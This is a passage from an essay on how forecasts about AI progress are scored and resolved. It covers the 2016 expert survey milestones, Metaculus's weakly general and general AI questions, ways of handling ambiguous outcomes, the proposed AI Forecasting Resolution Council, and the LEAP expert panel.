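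Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine milestones by then, close to the ten he counted. Their score would have been worse if they had made all their dates 1.5 times further away (0.27) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29). He also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average shuffle under his rules would score about 0.27. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 28% chance, would score 0.22. So the experts predicted the number of milestones well, but were hardly better than a flat guess at predicting which ones.

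Levermore worried that rounding down had treated the experts unfairly, but the rounding made almost no difference. Drawing straight lines between their stated points instead gives a score of 0.22.

The two graders disagreed on only one milestone, the history essay, which Alexander accepted and Levermore did not. Their agreement on the others is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had discussed the verdicts and Levermore had changed two of them. Alexander's method counts an essay in 2023 as a perfect hit for the experts, while Levermore's counts it against them. Levermore's cut-off came a year and a half before the essay's 50% date, so he scored it as a 10% forecast, and accepting it would have worsened the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24.

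### Three milestones marked both ways

One milestone was to play new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, better than the best human players. Respondents gave this a 50% chance within four years and 90% within six. No AI had done it by 2023, and Alexander found that this was the only case in which the experts had been 90% sure and wrong. But the survey asked what a top lab could do within a year if it chose to. A reader of Levermore's post thought this was probably achievable and labs had lost interest in Angry Birds. If so, the experts were right, but to confirm this a grader would have to ask specialists what labs could have built.

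The StarCraft II milestone required AI to beat "the best human" players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professionals more than half the time, but it did not work from video and had not shown that it could beat the very best player on equal terms. Levermore first marked this milestone as reached and later changed his mind.

The third milestone required AI to write Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting lists. Under the survey's wording, the system "is given only" a specification and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's Codex could write the code, but it had been trained on public programs that include quicksort. Codex therefore passes only if "given" refers to the request and doesn't also cover training. Both graders passed it.

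| Milestone | Strict reading | Loose reading | Experts' Brier score (strict, loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Not reached, since nobody had built it | Reached, since a lab could have | 0.21, 0.21 |
| StarCraft II | Not reached, since AlphaStar lacked video input | Reached, since it beat professionals | 0.21, 0.21 |
| Quicksort | Not reached, since Codex had trained on it | Reached, since the request did not include it | 0.19, 0.21 |

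The first two disputes don't affect the score because Levermore treated both milestones as 50% forecasts, which score 0.25 either way. The Quicksort milestone counted as a 10% forecast, so it scores 0.01 if AI failed and 0.81 if it succeeded.

Levermore first published a score of 0.19, before accepting that another milestone with a 10% forecast had been met. The milestone was to explain a program's moves in any computer game in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". Levermore accepted it after Alexander, in a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, described a partial game of chess in which ChatGPT had explained all its moves before it began making impossible ones. That one change raised the score to 0.21. The word "feels" makes this milestone easier for ChatGPT to meet, because a plausible explanation can satisfy a layman without being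 the real reason for the move.

Shortening a milestone can also change its meaning. Alexander's table describes one milestone as AI folding laundry "as well as the best humans", but the survey's wording required only the skill and speed of the median clothing-store employee. This made no difference in 2023, but it would matter for a robot that folds shirts competently.

### When the arrival date is in dispute

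Alexander's method needs an arrival date for each milestone, and he admits that finding one is "hard and subjective". When a forecast gives only a median date, a grader can calculate its error using the earliest and latest arrival dates that seem reasonable. If the forecast falls outside that range, graders agree on whether it was too early or too late and dispute only the size of the error, but if it falls inside, they can't agree on the direction either.

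With a three-point forecast, a grader can treat each calendar year as a separate question about whether AI had done the task by the end of that year. The median answers for the history essay were 10% by 2018, 50% by 2023 and 90% by 2031, and straight lines between these points give a probability for each year in between. The essay had to earn high grades and "pass plagiarism detectors". One grader might decide that AI managed this in 2022, while another, who counts software for spotting AI-written text as a plagiarism detector, might choose 2026.

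| By the end of | Forecast | Brier score if it arrived in 2022 | Brier score if it arrived in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2022 | 42% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2024 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2025 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2026 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The graders' dates differ by four years, but their scores differ by only 0.02 because they agree about 2021 and 2026 and the forecast stays close to 50% in the disputed years. If a forecaster had said 90% for all four of those years, each year would score 0.01 with the early date and 0.81 with the late one. A grader can publish both averages, or weight them by how many judges favour each date.

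The grader should choose the years and use the same ones for every forecaster. If forecasters could choose their own years, they would score best by naming next year for 10% and the year 3000 for 90%, since the event would almost certainly fall in between.

Scoring the points that people gave is also safer than scoring curves fitted to them. Adamczewski found that the curves in the original analysis could match two of a person's points but not always the third. In one case, the curve changed a respondent's 90% to 99.98%. Errors like this hardly affect an average over hundreds of people, but they could badly distort one person's score.

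### What later surveys and progress have changed

Alexander admired the 2016 respondents until he saw the results of the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions with mostly new people. The 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although he and two other judges agreed that a program called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, according to the judges, met five more milestones that the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

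He suspects that researchers give much the same waiting time whenever asked, such as five to ten years for anything that sounds moderately hard. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone's date moved back by three years. If he is right, the 2016 dates did well partly because AI progress happened to match the waiting times researchers habitually give. The flat 28% guess is also some evidence for this, since it did almost as well as the experts without any knowledge of the individual tasks.

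In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for the other 11. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were not yet available when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

The ten-year probabilities from 2016, which Levermore had left out because they weren't yet due, reached their date in mid-2026. The definition of "feasible" gives a lab another year, so a feat completed by mid-2027 can still count. Developments in mathematics have already changed how the forecasts look. The 2016 respondents gave a 5% chance that within ten years AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and those who named years put the 50% date in 2066.

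In 2026 AI proved dozens of new theorems. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews forecasts from that January, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. Its author first decided that this forecast had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous. A strict grader of the 2016 milestone could likewise object that it required AI to work without help and think of the theorems itself. The 5% forecast scores 0.90 if the grader counts the milestone as met and 0.0025 if not.

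The ten-year probabilities for all 32 milestones add up to about 13, the number that respondents giving probabilities expected to be met. Respondents who named years implied about 18 by the same date. Levermore's ten, plus the essay, the theorems and the Putnam competition (a university mathematics contest that is easier than research), make 13 without regrading translation, speech or robotics. A grader who counts 15 or 16 could call the researchers too cautious based on the first group's answers, or too optimistic based on the second's.

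## Metaculus's questions on when general AI arrives

Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their dates at any time, unlike the researchers in Grace's surveys, who gave theirs once. The platform publishes a running median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its two best-known questions concern the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Each replaces the vague term with four conditions that a single system has to meet.

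OpenAI introduced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), but both Metaculus questions stayed open. Most of the eight conditions are unresolved because a test is missing rather than because the AI systems have a known weakness.

### "Weakly general" AI

Anthony (2020) opened the first question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020 and set it to close in 2200. A typical college-educated person should find all four of its conditions easy to meet.

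| Condition | What it stood for | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently pass a Turing test as hard as the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Conversation that judges can't tell from a person's | Disputed |
| Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, such as Winogrande | Common sense | Almost certainly |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages | School-level reasoning | Yes |
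| Learn the game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Learning a new task quickly | Not shown |

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that ended before any chatbot won its silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on LessWrong, describes the format of the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, a judge spent 25 minutes typing to one chatbot and one person. To win silver, a chatbot had to fool at least two of the four judges. If the judges couldn't tell a chatbot from a person and had to guess, it would fool at least two of them 69% of the time. Metaculus's condition requires a system to pass "reliably", and it isn't clear whether 69% is reliable.

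Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted this condition as met in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5, which had passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute test. In their 15-minute games, which are closer to the Loebner format, GPT-5 fooled judges 59% of the time. A machine that had the same chance of fooling each of four judges would win silver 81% of the time.

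Jones and Bergen did not choose their judges for expertise, though. Metaculus's administrators have said they read the condition as meaning a test with reasonably well-informed judges, because earlier Loebner transcripts contain Winograd questions. The 2018 transcripts from AISB, the society that ran the contest, contain some, but they come from a preliminary round with 20 fixed questions, so they are weak evidence of how much the judges in the final knew. Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?* that scholars still disagree about whether language models have passed any version of the Turing test.

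Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the prize itself, and the platform resolved it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025 because the contest had ended. The weakly general question can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type that would win" the medal, so an equivalent test can replace the contest.

A Winograd question contains a pronoun that can be interpreted only with common sense. In one of the 2018 transcripts, somebody had to go to the toilet during a film because "it" was too long, and the chatbot had to work out what "it" was. In January 2015, according to Scientific American, about 50 researchers met to look for a replacement for the Turing test, and one result was a contest built from these puzzles. Mollick credited GPT-3 with meeting this condition. That looks wrong for Winogrande, the data set the question names, because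 GPT-3 scored about 78% on it in OpenAI's own tests and GPT-4 about 87%. Current models are much stronger, but researchers have mostly moved on to harder tests.

The SAT condition is the one AI has most clearly met. GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023, and 600 had been enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. But an earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), also required that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, a limit the current text doesn't have. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than that, so a strict reader could have ruled that every leading model failed this test of school mathematics, even in the year AI proved dozens of new theorems.

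Montezuma's Revenge is an adventure game from 1984. Players have to go a long way before they score any points, so early game-playing programs, which learned from their scores, got almost nowhere. DeepMind's Agent57 did well at it in 2020 but needed far more than 100 hours of practice. In 2023 Andy Matuschak, who called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", thought a specially tuned version could meet the other three conditions but would be too slow to play in real time.

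Speed is probably no longer the problem. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run cost $571. *Portal* is a three-dimensional puzzle game, and a system that can finish it alone could plausibly explore 24 rooms of the much older *Montezuma's Revenge*. The words "the equivalent of" may also allow someone to pause the game while the model thinks. No public run appears to have met the condition yet. If one does, people may argue about the word "learn", because Astra has presumably read guides to the game, just as Codex had seen quicksort before writing it.

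### One system for all four

The same system has to meet every condition. It must also be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it is doing in the game. Mollick credits three different models, so his count would not settle the question even if he were right about all of them. He listed the same three models again in March, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, so it can't take the remaining tests, and a newer model would have to repeat the Turing test.

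In 2020, the rule requiring a single system mattered because GPT-3 could write and Agent57 could play video games, but no system could do both. Wiring the two together would not have made a general one. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a 2025 essay, treats those two programs as having resolved the question "in spirit", which seems too generous for 2020. Now that one model can talk, solve mathematics problems and play games, the rule mainly prevents people from combining old results from separate systems.

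### "General" AI

The second question sets harder conditions, which only have to be possible for "at least some humans". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a Manifold market that mirrors the question, reprints its criteria.

| Condition | What it stood for | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Intelligence that survives hard questioning | Nobody appears to have run one |
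| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | Skill with physical objects | Not shown |
| Score 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Broad expert knowledge | Average yes; every subject uncertain |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt | Programming skill | Probably |

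In Metaculus's general AI question, an "adversarial" Turing test is one in which the judges must ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed, but the criteria don't define a pass. Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) defines one. Its judges and human participants must all be experts on how AI systems fail, and the machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With three judges and five human participants, a machine that the judges couldn't distinguish from a person would pass about 93% of the time, compared with 56% for a single trial under Kapor and Kurzweil's rules. In October 2025 this better-specified question had 175 forecasters, about a tenth as many as the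 general AI question.

AI seems furthest from meeting the model car condition. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes the nearest evidence, a set of tasks that Anthropic gave its models with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and people working with its help took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one alone in under ten minutes, failing only to reposition a ball properly. That is very fast progress, but assembling a model car requires a different skill, fitting small parts together.

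The third condition uses a question set now known as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Leading models have averaged above 90% since 2024. The minimum of 75% in each subject is a problem because the answer key contains mistakes. Researchers who audited the set in 2024 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a model could fail despite knowing virology perfectly or pass by having memorised the wrong answers. Companies now prefer to report results on harder programming tests than APPS, and a published APPS score is probably harder to find than a model with the required skill.

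### A demonstration, a statement or a vote

Either question can resolve when somebody demonstrates a system that meets all four of its conditions. It can also resolve without a test if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system could meet them. This rule is lenient toward companies, which have a commercial interest in making such claims. "Welcome to the AGI era" did not qualify, presumably because it was a claim about AGI in general and did not mention the specific tasks, such as those involving model cars or Montezuma's Revenge. If OpenAI's next announcement said that its system could meet all four of a question's conditions, and the administrators found the claim credible, that question could resolve the same day.

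The third route is a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. For weakly general AI, they vote only if people dispute whether a particular system qualifies. For general AI, they can vote without a dispute, so they could close the question before any system has built the car.

### What the median date means

Metaculus published medians for both questions as they changed over the year to October 2026.

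| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

By early December 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has about 1,900 forecasters, had moved to 15 April 2030. In October, the middle half of that forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For the question on weakly general AI, the middle half began on 23 September 2026, a date that passed without a resolution. An early date can still turn out to be right because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the ruling comes years later.

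People often quote these medians as dates for AGI in the ordinary sense. When the weakly general median was January 2026, The Decoder ran the headline *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, although human-like AI is much more ambitious than what the question required. In Manifold's *What will happen in 2026*, traders could bet that "Metaculus will predict AGI before 2030", which meant only that the general AI median would be earlier than 2030. In early December, that median was three and a half months after the cutoff.

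Critics object that the medians only forecast when the listed conditions will be met. Metaculus is partly to blame for people reading them as forecasts of general AI, since an early version of the weakly general question called any system that met its conditions "an artificial general intelligence". Even the harder question's conditions may be too easy to meet. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model with no way to develop new abilities could still meet them. The market's price implied a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't deserve the name AGI, but the market is tiny and its creator will resolve it by personal judgment.

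The conditions can also be too strict. If a machine could run a company and develop new medicines but nobody had connected it to a robot arm, most people would call it AGI long before the question closed.

The problem also affects forecasts that depend on when general AI arrives. In a Metaculus series about the world "five years after AGI", forecasters expected an employment-to-population ratio of 39.7% in the United States. They were presumably imagining machines that could take most jobs. If the general AI question resolves because of a system that can build a toy car but can't replace many workers, the five years will start too soon.

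One defense of the questions is that even a flawed target can show changes in opinion, provided it stays fixed. In early 2020, the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 2050. It later fell to October 2042, and about a year after that forecast, to January 2026. The SAT limit is far too small a change to explain a 24-year drop, so forecasters must have become much more optimistic about AI. Some of the drop may instead reflect new participants, because the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747 over the same period.

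The defence works less well for the period since then. In August 2025, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was April 2027, about 20 months away. In June 2026, it was June 2028, 24 months away. AI had improved greatly in those ten months, yet the median had moved 14 months later. Forecasters may have been waiting for someone to run the tests. If they always think there is a 50% chance that someone will run them within two years, the median stays two years away however capable AI becomes. The June 2026 median would then partly be a forecast of researchers' interest in testing AI on an old Atari game, which most readers don't want to track.

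Still, a forecast with a flawed definition is easier to grade than one with no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several groups' forecasts and points out that the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

### Metaculus's rules

The platform now has rules that would probably exclude both questions as they are written. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise writers to define their terms, match the title to the criteria, and plan for edge cases and the loss of a data source. A question should also pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could tell definitively whether the criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, and the guidelines recommend replacing it with several checkable questions, such as whether the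 US will lose first place in the GDP rankings before 2050.

A clairvoyant could see whether a robot had assembled a Ferrari, but would need to make a judgment to say whether a Turing test was "well-designed". The guidelines also let only administrators resolve questions and forbid writers to give that role to a question's author, yet both AI questions give their author a vote. Questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve are normally excluded unless they are important.

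In its FAQ, Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Administrators therefore follow the written text whenever they reasonably can. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He expects AI forecasters to help because they can cheaply answer whatever question a person actually has, though checking those answers will still require criteria.

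Administrators can clarify an open question, but they try not to change its meaning after people have forecast on it, because a change can put those forecasters at a disadvantage. The removal of the SAT limit, for example, would have hurt anyone who had chosen a late date because no large model could satisfy it. If a data source closes or becomes inadequate, administrators look for an equivalent unless the question rules that out.

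When none of this works, the platform can close a question without scoring it. It resolves the question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question does not cover them or relied on an assumption that failed. By that distinction, the Loebner medal question should have been annulled, since the contest had plainly ended. The choice did not affect the scores of the five people who had forecast on it, because neither outcome is worth any points.

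### Four ways to handle an unclear case

David Manheim, a researcher who has written about how to resolve forecasts, lists several options. The simplest is to read the criteria literally. A question in a Metaculus contest about a "Democratic majority" in the US Senate required 51 seats. The parties then tied at 50, and the vice president's vote gave the Democrats control. Most people would have called that a Democratic majority, but administrators applied the 51-seat requirement. Literal reading makes rulings predictable, but it rewards people for noticing a number in the small print.

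The second option is to write fallback rules in advance. For a question about COVID cases on a public dashboard, the rules might be to use the highest figure if the dashboard gives a range, to ask its owners for a number if it closes, and to extend the final month's trend if they don't answer. This suits a statistic that somebody will keep measuring. Writing such rules for AI is much harder, because the author of a 2020 question would have had to foresee that the Loebner Prize would not return, that chatbots would learn from nearly the whole web, and that companies would stop reporting scores on tests their models had mastered.

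The third option is to annul the question. Manheim dislikes this because forecasters get no feedback and feel they have wasted their time, and the person who wanted an answer gets none. The prediction market Augur reduced this problem by letting traders bet on "invalid" as an outcome. On a question about who was president of Venezuela in 2020, when two men claimed the office, a trader who foresaw the confusion could have profited by betting on "invalid".

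Finally, a question can resolve to a fraction. If rain stops a baseball game while the score is tied, each team could be credited with half a win. If one team is three runs ahead in the seventh inning, the result could be the share of past games that teams won from that position. The AI questions have no comparable record of past cases. If a system met three of the four conditions, the question might resolve to 0.75, but that would give the SAT the same weight as the Turing test, and scoring forecasts against a fraction also complicates the arithmetic. Manheim also considers having outside judges decide unclear cases.

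One reader proposed asking many nearly identical questions and grading them all literally, so that forecasters who read carefully would score better than those who didn't. Manheim thought this would cost too much. He estimated that if a couple of dozen forecasters each spend half an hour a week on one question, their time is already worth thousands of dollars a week.

### What annulment does to a score

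Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance. Six clearly happen, two clearly don't, and two are borderline. The Brier score is 0.04 for each event that happens and 0.64 for each that doesn't.

| The two borderline cases | Forecasts that count | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | 6 true, 2 false | 0.19 |
| Counted as true | 8 true, 2 false | 0.16 |
| Counted as false | 6 true, 4 false | 0.28 |

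Always saying 50% would score 0.25. If the borderline cases count as true, the forecaster beats that score and is perfectly calibrated, because eight of the ten events given an 80% chance happened. If the cases are annulled, the published score is a respectable 0.19, and readers can't tell from it that a stricter grader, who counted those cases as false, would have scored the forecaster worse than 0.25.

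An administrator who annuls only some of the borderline cases has even more influence over the score. Annulling one and counting the other as true gives a score of 0.17, while counting the other as false gives 0.24. A platform can limit this influence by publishing its reasons, or by reporting the best and worst possible scores beside the official one.

The possibility of annulment also changes which forecast is best. A forecaster might think there is a 10% chance that an AI system will clearly meet a set of conditions by 2030, a 40% chance that every system will clearly fall short, and a 50% chance that the result will be too unclear to settle and the question will be annulled. Only the clear outcomes affect the score, so the best forecast is 10 out of 50, or 20%. A reader would take that as confidence that little will happen by 2030, although the forecaster thinks it more likely than not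 that some system will meet the conditions or come close enough to cause a dispute.

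## Expert panels that decide what happened

A platform can have someone rule on an unclear question instead of annulling it. In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber proposed a standing group for this, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. It would take requests from any forecasting project, unlike the committee Kapor and Kurzweil had set up for a single bet. Its members would be volunteer AI researchers. Parallel, a small company the two ran, would manage the council with a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity.

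Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted the council to do more than resolve badly written questions. If forecasters know from the start that competent people will judge the outcome, a platform can ask questions that no fixed criteria could settle. The two had four kinds of such questions in mind.

| Kind of question | Example | What the judges have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Could someone have built a superhuman Othello program with the technology of 2020? | What would have happened if someone had tried |
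| Similarity | Is a program that plays a new version of the video game Dota 2 as good as one that played the old version? | How results on different tests compare |
| Definition of terms | Did a program learn a game without "hard-coded domain knowledge"? | Whether a case falls under a term |
| Valuation | How plausible will a certain plan for making AI safe seem in three years? | How good or promising something is |

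In the Othello example, someone in 2000 forecasts that by 2020 a program will play better than any human after learning only from games against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered chess and Go that way by 2020, so the same design would very plausibly have worked for Othello. But if nobody had built the Othello version, the forecast failed on a literal reading. A careful forecaster would therefore have spent most of their effort guessing whether anyone would take an interest in Othello, although the forecast was supposed to be about learning methods. The Angry Birds milestone in the survey by Grace and her colleagues had the same defect.

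Lagerros and Goldhaber would ask the judges to imagine that someone had run the experiment with 2020's technology and limited resources, and to say whether they were more than 95% confident that it would have succeeded. A judge who thinks success was 90% likely would have to answer no. The limit on resources needs a figure too, since a program that anyone could train for $10,000 and one that would cost $100 million are very different achievements.

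Similarity questions seem the easiest for experts to judge well. Researchers often abandon one benchmark for a harder one, as they did with the APPS programming problems in Metaculus's general AI question. A panel that knew both tests could say with some confidence whether a system's score on the harder one meant it would have passed the easier one. Forecasters could then think about how good the systems would become and ignore which test researchers would be using.

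Valuation questions are much riskier because the judges' opinion is the outcome, and there is no separate fact to check it against. Lagerros and Goldhaber therefore advised choosing evaluators whose opinions would be harder to forecast than the thing they were evaluating. Otherwise, a forecaster who had talked to an evaluator could outscore one who had read all the research.

### What became of the council

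Lagerros and Goldhaber planned a council that would start with at least five members and perhaps grow to twenty or more. Each member would be at least a PhD student in AI, and together they would represent several organisations and branches of the field. About once a quarter, they would decide a batch of questions by majority vote. The estimated workload per batch was five to nine hours for each member, or 25 to 45 hours for a council of five. Members would receive a symbolic fee.

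Parallel's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, the form for submitting questions, asked for the exact wording that council members would see and told the applicant to show forecasters the same words. Parallel might also prepare a briefing on the evidence, which would save the members time but give its author some influence over the verdict.

The council opened in a trial version, and it is unclear whether it ever ruled on anything. Four years later, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list recommended to Open Philanthropy, suggested a "resolution council" for questions that could not otherwise be resolved. *Long list of AI questions* puts the same phrase in square brackets, and its introduction explains that this wording would help "if you had a resolution council willing to go through the effort". This suggests that no council was available by then, though it doesn't show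 what the original one did.

The list helps show where judges are needed. One question is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The terms are fairly clear, but China probably won't publish the figure, so the council would have to estimate it. Another is how quickly AI methods will become more efficient, measured by how many times the computing needed to reach a given score halves, averaged over a database of benchmarks. If a score took 800 units of computing in April 2023 and takes 100 in 2030, the requirement has halved three times, since log₂(800/100) = 3. The formula is precise, but somebody would have to estimate most of the inputs.

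The list also includes the risk that a training run ten or more times the size of GPT-4's would lead to human extinction or a permanent takeover by AI. A council could estimate that risk, but according to the list's own introduction to the question, the council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". That is a good reason to leave such questions unscored, because the estimate would be just another forecast, made without the kind of later evidence that judges have when they look back at 2030 to score forecasts from 2020.

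### A dictionary with case law

*Dictionary* (Lagerros and Goldhaber, 2019) describes the council's companion, a set of standards for interpreting AI terms precisely. Writing a good question could take many hours, and each forecasting project was solving the same problems again. The Good Judgment Project had answered about 500 questions in four years. Lagerros and Goldhaber guessed that understanding the future of AI might take between 1,400 and 42,000, in which case question writers would need definitions they could reuse.

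According to the dictionary, a job is "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median employee, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. A machine that replaced a worker on $25 an hour could cost up to $250,000 an hour. This is far looser than the standard in Grace's surveys, where machines had to be cheaper than people. The entry lists elevator operator as a job that was automatable in 2019, and ambulance driver and epidemiologist as jobs that were not.

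Parallel Forecast considered turning such definitions into functions, so that a writer could ask about HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000). HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence, and the numbers are the share of occupations, the months of training and the multiple of human cost. Changing the last number to 1 would make the milestone much harder to reach. Two people who disagreed about when "human-level AI" would arrive could at least see whether they had chosen different numbers.

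Each question could be tagged with the dictionary's version number, so that improving a definition later wouldn't change what earlier forecasters had predicted. A writer who wanted a different meaning could mark the word with a caret. Parallel aimed to have each definition capture some natural category, and to warn writers about words that different groups used differently. It did not try to get AI researchers to agree on what the terms meant. That is enough for new questions, but it helps little with a forecast by someone who had never seen the dictionary.

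People can disagree about how to apply even a careful definition. Parallel defines a "single actor" to include legal entities and any legally binding partnership between them, and gives Alphabet and Apple together as an example of what doesn't count. But Google, which Alphabet owns, has long had a contract with Apple to supply the iPhone's default search engine. A literal reader could ask whether that contract makes the two companies a partnership, and somebody would have to rule that it doesn't.

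Another trap was the question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" If the US government had taken over General Motors in a financial crisis, the answer might have been yes, because the company had a division researching self-driving cars. Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted writers to record such cases in the dictionary, and they wanted the council to add its verdicts. They compared the result to English common law, in which judges build up the meaning of a rule case by case.

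One weakness of the plan was that panel members could vote without giving reasons. A common-law judgment helps later courts mainly because the judge explains it. If five researchers ruled that a program had used hard-coded knowledge but did not say which part of the program led them to that conclusion, the next person to write a question would learn very little from the ruling.

### Forecasting the judges

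When a panel decides the outcome, forecasters earn the best score by predicting the panel's verdict. Suppose the judges say yes 90% of the time when the event has occurred and 20% of the time when it has not. Someone who is 90% sure the event will occur should expect a yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Under a proper scoring rule, their best forecast is therefore 83% rather than 90%.

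| Belief that the event will occur | Best forecast of the verdict |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 89.3% |

With these judges, the forecast with the best expected score always falls between 20% and 90%. The distortion is worst for unlikely events. Forecasters who report their actual belief without adjusting for the judges add only 0.005 to their expected Brier score if that belief is 90%, but 0.034, about seven times as much, if it is 5%. A forecaster who rightly thinks a bold claim is very unlikely therefore has a strong reason to report a higher probability.

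A reader who knows both error rates can undo the adjustment by subtracting 0.2 from the forecast and dividing by 0.7. In practice nobody knows the rates, and forecasters will guess differently. If another person is also 90% sure of the event but thinks the judges say yes 99% of the time when it has occurred and 5% when it has not, that person should forecast almost 90%. The two forecasts differ by nearly seven points even though both people consider the event equally likely. Correcting the scores for judges' errors is possible but also requires good estimates of the rates.

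When a question's terms are vague, a panel may not have a meaningful error rate. Judges can be wrong about whether a robot assembled a model car, but if they disagree about whether a machine has "human-comparable cognitive performance", there may be no fact that would show which of them is right. The panel is then deciding part of what the question means, and forecasters have to guess what it will decide.

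### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has put this into practice on a larger scale. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies. The panel, known as LEAP, had 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Each survey has five or six questions, which the organisers prefer to resolve with published data or commissioned research. Where neither is available, they plan to ask the panellists on the resolution date for a "nowcast", their best estimate of the true value at that time.

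Nowcasts could help because published data are sometimes unreliable. One question was about the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The organisers showed panellists a starting figure of 2% from a working paper, but a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which similar pooled expert estimates proved accurate. Still, if economists can't measure something to within a factor of four, a few hundred experts may share a mistaken impression of it.

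Some questions are about the panel itself, such as what percentage of panellists will agree at the end of 2030 that problems like made-up information, shallow reasoning or a lack of long-term memory seriously limit the best AI systems. This is a valuation question, and the answer will be precise even if the panellists are wrong about AI.

For a similar question in the first survey, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

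The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can be far from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". For example, an expert might think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. LEAP scores such estimates by their squared error, so 35% is also the answer with the best expected score. If another expert with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, their answer would imply that they think the chance of rapid progress is only about 5%.

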